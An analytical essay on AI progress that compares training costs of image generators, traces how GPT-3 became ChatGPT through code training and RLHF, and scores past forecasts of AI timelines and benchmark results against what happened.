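PixArt-α, by Chen and others, beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on both FID and GenEval with an eighth of the training time. MicroDiT, by Sehwag and colleagues, took 3.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, less than GPT-2, and cost $1,890, or 1/118 of what they calculate for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the same prices. Its FID is slightly worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5's and its GenEval score slightly better. Gokaslan and others, cited by Sehwag and colleagues, kept the basic design and trained a model like Stable Diffusion 2 for under $50,000. The original would cost about $300,000 at Sehwag and colleagues' prices.

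MicroDiT's savings come mostly from processing less of each picture. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of pictures, the number of parameters and the number of patches into which the program divides each picture. Sehwag and colleagues hid 75 percent of the patches from the main network during most of the training. Simply hiding them made the pictures much worse, raising the error in a small test from 3.79 to 16.5. When a small network mixed information between patches before they were hidden, the error rose only to 5.03.

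The real saving is smaller than 118-fold because the figure leaves out the training of earlier models that MicroDiT relies on, including an autoencoder from a later version of Stable Diffusion and a ready-made text encoder. Sehwag and colleagues also did not count the computing needed to prepare captions and compress pictures. Of the 37 million training images, 15 million were made with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, so MicroDiT partly copies the systems it competes with, much as a small language model does when trained on a larger one's text.

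FID is also a weak measure of image quality. Sehwag and colleagues trained a second version of their model without the synthetic pictures, and the two versions had nearly identical scores, 12.66 and 12.72. Yet when GPT-4o stood in for human judges on one set of test captions, it preferred the pictures from the version trained with synthetic data 63 percent of the time and those from the other version 21 percent. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) reports that FID does not improve steadily over the last steps of removing noise, even though the pictures do. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of chance variation in the scores, finds that guidance compresses the range of FID values, which makes good and mediocre models harder to tell apart. Replicate's page states that Stable Diffusion's developers did not optimise for FID.

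FID on COCO would be a misleading measure for Midjourney, because it gives better scores to images that resemble photographs. Holz told The Verge that the company wanted its pictures not to look like photographs.

There seems to be no published halving time for image generation comparable to Ho and colleagues' eight months for language models or to the estimates for image classifiers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* credits better algorithms, more compute and larger datasets for the progress in image generation but does not separate their effects. Based on the table, the training time needed fell roughly 6-fold a year from Stable Diffusion's release to PixArt-α and 12-fold a year from Stable Diffusion's release to MicroDiT, which means it halved about every three to five months. Two comparisons with the same starting point do not establish a trend, particularly when Stable Diffusion's developers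 had no great need to economise. The figures describe catch-up progress and are below Scher's best guess of 20-fold a year for language models.

### Shared causes or coincidence

The image generators of 2022 clearly had common causes. DALL·E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all used diffusion and guidance, which researchers had described publicly, and developers could build on one another's work. Stability AI paid for much of the work on Stable Diffusion, and one of its representatives said on the podcast swyx backup pod that the company had also given Midjourney grants for its beta. Shared methods and funding are therefore enough to explain why the image services appeared so close together, without appealing to a trend in compute and algorithms.

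The link between image generators and ChatGPT is weaker. Holz told The Verge that image tools came from two breakthroughs, one in understanding language and one in creating images. Chatbots share the first. The encoders that process captions are transformers, and Imagen's encoder is a language model that Google had built for other purposes. Both kinds of system also needed powerful GPUs and huge amounts of web data, and OpenAI worked on both. Midjourney's use of its customers' preferences also resembles the ranking of replies that OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

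The second breakthrough had no counterpart in text generation. ChatGPT did not need diffusion, guidance or compressed pictures, and the denoising network in Stable Diffusion was mostly an older image-processing design rather than a transformer. If Rombach and colleagues had published two years later than they did, Stable Diffusion would probably have come later or cost more, but ChatGPT could still have appeared in November 2022.

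The shared causes can explain why both kinds of product arrived in the early 2020s, but not why they arrived within a few months of each other. That closeness needs no special explanation. If GPUs, transformers and web data made both products possible within the same three years, and the two dates were otherwise random and unconnected, they would fall within four and a half months of each other 23 percent of the time. If the dates could fall anywhere in a decade, the chance would be about 7 percent.

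## How GPT-3 became ChatGPT

GPT-3 could already write fluent paragraphs in May 2020, thirty months before ChatGPT opened to the public. In the meantime, OpenAI trained a better base model (one that has only been pre-trained), partly on computer code. The company also used human ratings to teach models to follow instructions, added conversations to the training, and put the result on a free web page. Of these changes, only the better base model would stand out on a chart of pre-training compute.

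### A base model that had read code

GPT-3 had no post-training, so users had to write careful prompts to get answers, usually with a few worked examples. Sam Altman recalled in *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Building the 'Core AI Subscription' for Your Life* (Inference by Sequoia) that customers had built few great businesses on GPT-3 but loved talking to it on OpenAI's test page, although it "was terrible at chat".

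OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-3 on code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and called it Codex. Rickard's *GPT Lineage* says the company later combined this code training with its work on following instructions to make code-davinci-002. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI called the resulting family GPT-3.5 and had trained it on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before it launched ChatGPT, so customers had been using these models for months under other names.

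GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, a level Pachocki associates with fluent conversation. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from training on code. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-3.5 was good at both language and code, and that he knew of no public experiments on whether training on code improves a model's reasoning. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training compute. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it would have been about 12 times as high by early 2022, when GPT-3.5 finished training, so a larger run could explain a good part of the improvement.

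### Training on human ratings

When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote more story requests of the same kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they tuned GPT-3 to carry out such requests and called the result InstructGPT.

Their main technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was not new. Schulman told Manke, a writer at UC Berkeley, that OpenAI researchers had first tried it on Atari games and simulated robots, then on summarizing text. The first paper dates from 2017, the same year as the transformer.

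OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Most of the prompts came from customers using earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page.

| Step | What goes in | What the training optimises | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation | About 13,000 prompts, with answers that contractors wrote | Prediction of the contractors' answers | A version of GPT-3 that imitates them |
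| 2. Reward model | About 33,000 prompts, with contractors' rankings of the models' answers | Prediction of which answer a contractor prefers | A model that gives any answer a score |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 prompts, without human answers or rankings | The score of the model's own answers | InstructGPT |

In step 2, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs, and for each pair the training reduces the loss

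loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))))

- r₁ is the score that the reward model gives to the answer the contractor preferred.
- r₂ is the score that it gives to the other answer.

The part in the outer brackets is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the contractor prefers the first answer. If r₁ is 2 points higher than r₂, the estimate is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If r₁ is 2 points lower, the estimate is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by raising r₁ relative to r₂.

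In step 3, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training program adjusts the language model to increase

r − β × ln(P/P₀) + γ × ln T

- r is the score of the answer.
- P is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and P₀ the probability that the model from step 1 would have given it.
- T is the probability that the model gives to a passage of ordinary pre-training text.
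- β and γ set the strength of the second and third terms.

The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so a language model trained only to maximise the score could write answers that score well but that people dislike. The term with β discourages this by penalising answers that the model from step 1 would have been unlikely to write. The term with γ keeps training the model on ordinary prediction. Without it, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation.

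### How raters compared InstructGPT with GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. They scored each model by how often contractors preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter model from step 1. On this measure, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters scored higher than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In direct comparisons of the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

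Customers had written the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and also used raters who had produced none of the training data. The results hardly changed.

The study has other limits. OpenAI wrote the rating instructions and tested its own models. Most of the contractors were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96 percent of the data was in English. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. They also had to guess, from the prompt alone, what the customer had wanted.

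Most importantly, the test measured which answers people preferred, and people may prefer a model's answers even if it doesn't know more. On the TruthfulQA test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, though the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3. All the InstructGPT models still made simple mistakes. For example, when a researcher asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model accepted the false premise and offered several explanations.

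### What a count of pre-training compute misses

Based on figures from Ouyang and colleagues, tuning the 175-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for imitation and 5 × 10²¹ for reinforcement learning. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the two tuning runs added 1.8 percent. Training compute that doubles every six months grows by that much in about five days.

The effect on users was much larger. All sizes of GPT-3 were pre-trained on about the same amount of text, so the 1.3-billion-parameter model used roughly 1/135 as much compute as the largest. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute takes more than three years to grow 135-fold. By the raters' measure, tuning made up for that whole difference while using very little compute.

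OpenAI argued in January 2022 that the tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The company reasoned that tuning could teach a model little that was new, because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pre-training. On that account, pre-training compute is still a reasonable guide to what a model could do, but a bad guide to what an ordinary user gets from it. GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT, for example, had the same pre-training compute.

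### Adding conversation

Schulman had earlier worked on WebGPT, a model that used a web browser to answer questions. He told Patel that people who get an answer always want to ask a follow-up question, so the next version had to be conversational. His team began with GPT-3.5 and worked on the chat assistant for most of 2022.

ChatGPT's training followed InstructGPT's three steps with different data. OpenAI had trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. It mixed these with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. For the rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

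One reason conversation worked better than instructions alone, Schulman told Patel, was that the task was clearer. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is vague for both the model and the person rating it, whereas most people have an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. Raters could therefore judge more consistently, and the model behaved more consistently too. It also got better at recognising the limits of what it knew.

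OpenAI's announcement compares how InstructGPT and ChatGPT responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT's response accepted the premise and described Columbus as very excited. ChatGPT's response noted that he died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit. OpenAI chose the example, but it shows an improvement on a weakness that Ouyang and colleagues had reported in InstructGPT, a tendency to accept false premises.

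When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it already had a stronger model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. Schulman recalled that the first tuned versions of GPT-4 sometimes gave amazing answers and sometimes unhinged ones. Staff were excited enough about them to forget about chat for a while but considered them unready for release, so OpenAI introduced the public to modern chatbots with the weaker model.

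### The launch

The chatbot's makers expected little. Schulman told Manke that the 30 or 40 friends and relatives who had tried it "basically liked it" but that nobody raved. Liam Fedus, who also worked on it, remembered the trial as encouraging (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, MIT Technology Review). He still thought the chatbot's odds of success were poor, because so many general-purpose chatbots had failed before.

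TechYes (2024) reports that the team considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding until Schulman argued for keeping it general, and that some people wanted to wait for GPT-4. The OpenAI Podcast's *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five answers acceptable. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, as a "research preview".

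OpenAI employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023). ChatGPT had a million users in its first five days, according to a tweet by OpenAI's president that the article cites. The site kept failing in the following weeks because OpenAI ran out of GPUs and database connections. Altman told staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

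Later figures are less certain. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day after two months, according to two people who knew the figures. He has less trust in the more famous figure of 100 million, which came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions.

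Even at the lower figure, the number of users doubled about every 11 days between the first week and the end of January, if both counts define a user the same way. At 4.5-fold a year, training compute grows by less than 30 percent in two months. The number of users grew because people told one another about ChatGPT. Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill with screenshots of its answers, and told Manke that people learned new uses by watching how others used it.

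### Was it the interface or the model?

Several of the people who built ChatGPT describe it as a new interface to an existing ability, which would mean that only access changed suddenly. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year and that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable. Schulman told Heaven that standard benchmarks showed little difference between the models, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable.

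Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) extends this argument to users. By 2022 most office work already took place on computers, so people could try a chatbot on their own tasks the day they heard about it. The essay compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had computers and modems.

The other explanation is that GPT-3.5 and its tuning had made a chatbot reliable enough for ordinary people. Schulman also gave this explanation, telling Manke that ChatGPT was "maybe slightly above threshold" in how seldom it made things up. People had been able to chat with GPT-3 for two years, but doing so never became widely popular. GPT-3's test page was built for developers, not the public, which weakens this evidence.

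VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reports that two days before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI gave developers text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model tuned with RLHF. Only ChatGPT became a sensation, which favours the explanation that access mattered. Schulman told Patel that adding a chat page to OpenAI's other instruction-following model from around that time would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT, though that model wrote better poetry and was worse at facts and at knowing its limits. The two releases therefore differed much more in ease of use than in reliability.

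Free access was evidently not enough to make a language model succeed. Meta opened Galactica to the public the same month ChatGPT came out, and took it offline after it generated false research, according to TechYes. But Galactica was meant for scientific writing, where invented facts are especially harmful. ChatGPT also sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, as OpenAI warned, but its users may have been more forgiving because they were often using it for fun.

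Google's LaMDA is less informative because Google had described it in research papers but had not released it as a general product, so nobody knows how the public would have received it. Judging by the examples in the papers, Schulman thought Google's chatbots were very good at conversation but mostly suited to entertainment, such as pretending to be a character, and could not help with a task like rewriting code. If he was right, they lacked some of the usefulness that brought people back to ChatGPT.

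Even people who agree that the model mattered disagree about which part of it did. In the comments on Paul Christiano's 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, replied that GPT-3.5 was a much more capable base model than GPT-3, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker. He also argued that training on good sample conversations alone would have worked nearly as well as RLHF.

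The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which became notorious for hostile replies after its release in early 2023. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft tuned it on conversations without RLHF. If that guess is right, Bing Chat is an example of a strong base model with a chat page that was still a poor product. Another commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, a difference that ordinary benchmarks would mostly miss.

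The evidence fits a gradual rise in usefulness better than a threshold. On the OpenAI Podcast, OpenAI staff said there was no single level of ability at which a model becomes useful to everyone. A chatbot much like ChatGPT was probably impossible before GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022. After that, the date depended on OpenAI's choices. If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4, as some employees wanted, the chatbot would have come out around March 2023. Christiano thought that release would have closed the gap between what people believed about language models and what the models could do. OpenAI's decisions about access could therefore have moved the launch by about a year, but probably not by much more.

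## Forecasts tested against what happened

If steady trends explain the arrival of ChatGPT and Midjourney, someone who followed those trends should have been able to predict roughly when they would arrive. ChatGPT's launch date depended partly on OpenAI's choices, so a forecast of a fluent public chatbot between early 2022 and the end of 2023 would count as a success.

### Computers compared with the brain

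The oldest forecasts predicted when a cheap computer would match the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴. Moravec then plotted the computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, extended the curve and concluded that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

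The hardware forecast was nearly right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP a second. Moravec also foresaw that makers would train programs on much larger computers at the factory and copy the results to many smaller machines, as developers now do. But he thought AI would have to wait for affordable machines, because nobody would use a computer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate a person when people were so much cheaper. GPT-4's final training run alone, however, cost about $40 million.

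Moravec also kept raising his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled putting it at 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, as he changed his method of scaling up from nerve cells. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a hundredfold increase in the estimate delays the predicted date by 13 years. The estimate also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. A computer doing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 95 years to train GPT-3.

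The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended a similar curve too steeply. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 a computer costing a few thousand dollars would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, his estimate of the brain's speed. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) found that even an Apple desktop costing more than $10,000 performed about 1.1 × 10¹³, over 1,000 times less. With price-performance doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, a gap of that size takes 20 to 25 years to close.

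Kurzweil's date for AI has held up much better than his hardware curve. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted a machine that could do anything a human can by 2029, while experts at a Stanford conference expected it to take a hundred years on average. His forecast included passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. His later book kept 2029 for the Turing test, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. ChatGPT makes 2029 look far more reasonable than a century. But if good conversation arrived while cheap computers were still hundreds of times below the level Kurzweil set for matching the brain, it did not depend on them reaching that level.

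### Cotra's report on biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when human-level AI would arrive by combining the brain comparison with trends in spending and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation, which funds much of the work on AI safety, had asked her for the forecast. Cotra estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system by weighting several comparisons with biology, including the computation that a human brain performs and the computation that all animals performed during evolution. She then extended the growth of effective compute until it reached those levels, which gave a median date in the early 2050s.

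*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, revisits Cotra's report, drawing on a comparison of such forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra was close on the growth of spending and the price of computing, but she ignored that training runs were getting longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at 30 percent a year. Epoch's figure was 200 percent, a tripling of efficiency each year. Over the thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Cotra's rate multiplies efficiency by 1.9 and Epoch's by 16.

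Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She chose a slower rate because large groups of researchers had worked directly on those image benchmarks, while nobody could yet work directly on a system as capable as the one she was forecasting. Alexander replies that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that matching the 2012 classifier was easy.

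A similar error affected a later model by Tom Davidson, which added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* reports that effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year, whereas Davidson had assumed 2.5-fold. A millionfold increase takes 15 years at Davidson's rate and less than six at the reported one.

The algorithmic rate may not explain Cotra's late date, because the rate is still very uncertain. If Whitfill's argument about Ho and colleagues' data is right, methods for language models have improved by little more than 10 percent a year, so Cotra's 30 percent was too high and her late date would need another explanation.

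Critics of the Bio Anchors forecast fault its estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that making this estimate was the hard part of the problem, and that averaging several guesses helps only if the method behind them is sound. More than 90 percent of the computation in the evolution estimate comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems had little to do with how humans evolved. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, leaving the plausible ones in the middle. The critic doubts the middle estimates too, because the same process produced them.

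David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem in a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged that 2020 algorithms were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, yet even at Cotra's own rate of 30 percent a year, algorithms improve 190-fold in twenty years. Her starting point therefore contained little information about the state of AI in 2020.

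Nobody can yet score a forecast for the 2050s. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median to 2040, and Alexander calls the original date implausible. Her compute trends held up better because she could measure them directly from long records of spending and chip prices, whereas nobody had observed how much compute human-level ability requires.

### What GPT-3 seemed to predict

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after GPT-3's release, forecast that larger language models would keep gaining abilities because GPT-3 had continued the scaling curves of much smaller models. Branwen had half expected those curves to start bending before models reached 100 billion parameters. The essay also relied on Moravec, whose predicted dates for the first crude AI systems seemed to be holding up.

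Branwen thought that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of GPUs and perhaps $10 million to $100 million. The estimated cost of GPT-4 falls in that range. Branwen also expected models to beat many benchmarks before they reached 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, which tests common sense by asking what an ambiguous word refers to. The capability scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that GPT-4 would get about 83 percent on WinoGrande and GPT-5 about 93 percent, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Chinchilla later showed that a smaller model trained on more text could do better, which made parameter count a poor basis for such a forecast.

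Branwen was wrong about how companies would react. He wrote in the essay that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an "arms race", because so few organisations believed in scaling. Less than three years later, the New York Times used the same phrase in a headline about what ChatGPT had started.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Branwen wrote that "the curves have not bent". That was correct, but the curves alone gave no reason to expect a popular chatbot that year, even though ChatGPT was only six months away. Such a forecast would have needed to answer a question from the 2020 essay, "How do we predict what emerges when?" Branwen was more confident in a comment quoted under *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, calling even the dates predicted by early believers in scaling "more or less correct". But those predictions specified only decades, which is too broad to explain why ChatGPT arrived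 in 2022.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what such curves can predict. Christiano expected AI to improve smoothly by most measures that matter, including test scores, the money it earns and the jobs it does. He thought GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that it mainly showed existing trends continuing when pessimists had predicted, on weak grounds, that they would break.

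Yudkowsky accepted that the curves were smooth but thought they measured the wrong thing. People want to know when humans will land on the Moon, he argued, and a smooth trend in brain size over the last million years would not tell them. GPT-2 had shocked him, and GPT-3 went further by being useful without retraining, given only a well-written prompt. His example was Moravec, who had correctly predicted when a $10 million supercomputer would reach a certain speed, though nobody knew what that speed implied for AI. Yudkowsky said one would need to have watched the same history on other planets to find out.

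Branwen argued for distrusting trend lines even when they have held for years, because each method improves quickly and then levels off, and the overall line stays straight only if researchers find a new method in time. In computer Go, Branwen's example, programs that only searched through possible moves had stopped improving well below the level of the best human players, and AlphaGo passed them by adding neural networks.

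The disagreement was hard to test because the two sides preferred different evidence. Christiano offered forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores and challenged Yudkowsky to propose another measure. Yudkowsky replied that the important milestones are often hard to define even afterwards, and so are hard to bet on. This makes his view hard to refute, but it also means that the view could not have predicted when ChatGPT would arrive.

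Christiano and Yudkowsky did record different forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, since both had thought it unlikely.

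### Surveys and prize contests

AI researchers had also given dates for specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reported a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast was that AI would write high-school essays as well as people by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays in late 2022 and GPT-4 wrote better ones a few months later, so the forecast was about three years late. That is a reasonable error for a ten-year forecast, but the date falls outside the window for ChatGPT, and it came from the respondents' judgement, not from a stated trend.

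Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had built some of the tests, ran a forecasting contest that can be scored more exactly. In August 2021, professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind began predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first predictions with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*.

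| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to mislead | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach about 50 percent only in 2025. It was 6.9 percent when the contest opened, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected progress even that fast. Google published the 50.3 percent result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts closed. A one-day delay would have made the MATH forecast look far better, which is a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from any single date.

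Poor effort does not explain the error. Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which probably made some ranges too narrow. But Steinhardt also paid the Samotsvety group, chosen for its good record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. The group gave roughly a 25 percent chance that the 2026 result would exceed 50.3 percent.

Growth in compute was only part of what the forecasters missed. The MATH results available in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 models that answered without first writing out their reasoning. Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, worked step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts. Even a forecaster who predicted the growth of training runs perfectly would still have had to estimate how much those changes would help.

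Some forecasts improved after that surprise. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the results a year later fell at the 41st percentile of his range for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (generalists with strong records) initially saw only a 5 percent chance that the MATH score would pass 55 percent by 2024, because they had not taken account of Minerva. The score reached 69.6 percent in 2023.

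An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI, which also offered prize money, had underestimated benchmark progress too. Neither Steinhardt's questions nor Branwen's and Cotra's forecasts gave a date for text-to-image generators. Extending existing curves would have been a weak guide to the generators' arrival anyway, because they depended on new methods.

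### Three ways to miss the date

A forecast can go wrong because its inputs grow faster or slower than expected, because the forecaster misjudges how inputs turn into ability, or because the forecaster sets the wrong threshold of ability or compute for the event.

| Forecast | Growth of inputs | Conversion into ability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Nearly right for cheap hardware | Assumed that ability follows hardware | Rose 100-fold in about two decades |
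| Kurzweil | Over 1,000 times too high for 2019 | Same assumption | 200 times Moravec's |
| Cotra | Close for compute, probably too slow for algorithms | Treated better methods as extra compute | Taken from biology and disputed |
| Branwen | Right about the cost of the next models | Right that abilities would grow, without naming them | None |
| Hypermind's forecasters | Not stated | Much too slow on MATH | Not needed for a score on a fixed date |

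An error in the estimated compute threshold shifts the forecast date less when inputs grow quickly. If the true requirement is ten times the forecaster's guess, the date moves by 6.6 years when computing power doubles every two years, by about 18 months when training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and by 11 months when effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Moravec's approach therefore could not have been precise, even with a perfect hardware curve. By 2020 inputs were growing so fast that a guess within a factor of ten would have dated the arrival of a fluent chatbot to within a year or two.

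Nobody had a guess at the loss needed for fluent conversation, since even OpenAI could connect the two only after its models had reached that loss. The missing threshold was the most serious of the three errors in forecasting ChatGPT because no further data on chips or algorithms could have revealed it.

### Trends after 2022

Since 2022, forecasters have been able to extend trends in capability directly, without first converting compute into capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues did this with a scale that combines benchmarks. On that scale, the models that were the most capable at release improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

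Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a straight line to models released before September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line fell slightly below the actual results. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a kind that OpenAI introduced that September. The researchers had deliberately chosen the most unfavourable cutoff they could, so the small error is encouraging for year-ahead forecasts.

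A line with a bend in April 2024 fits the data better. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the bend and by 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast. The contrast is sharper in individual models' scores, which rose by only 0.21 from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 0.84 over the next fourteen months, to GPT-5.

The evidence for the acceleration is suggestive. Ho, Denain and colleagues had decided to count an acceleration only if the speed at least doubled, and the 1.95-fold increase falls just short. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and up to 54 percent in the worst conditions. They recommend using the procedure to flag possible changes for further study.

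Epoch AI found a similar result with its own index, but it developed that index from the same method, so the two findings are not independent. Using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, it found growth of 8.3 points a year up to 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the speedup is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Two straight lines scored better than one in 80 to 90 percent of tests on resampled data, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. Epoch did not test a smooth curve that steepens gradually, so its analysis does not yet show whether the pace changed suddenly or accelerated steadily.

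Because of the bend, a forecast made in April 2024 would have been too low. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, the best score would have reached about 142 by December 2025. It reached about 154, and OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142 in December 2024. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled again after October 2025 suggests that the newer trend may not last either. Progress could also slow. Whitfill and colleagues argue that growth in compute probably drives the lengthening of the tasks that AI agents can complete, in which case slower growth in compute would slow that trend too.

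The index is least informative about the period before ChatGPT. Epoch dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022 and gives it 118.6 points, about 9 more than the best model two months earlier, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG. At the pre-2024 rate, such a gain would take a year. But the error ranges overlap, at 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and 94 to 127 for the older model, so nobody can tell from these scores whether ability jumped in early 2022 or stayed on trend. Epoch urges caution with data from before 2023.

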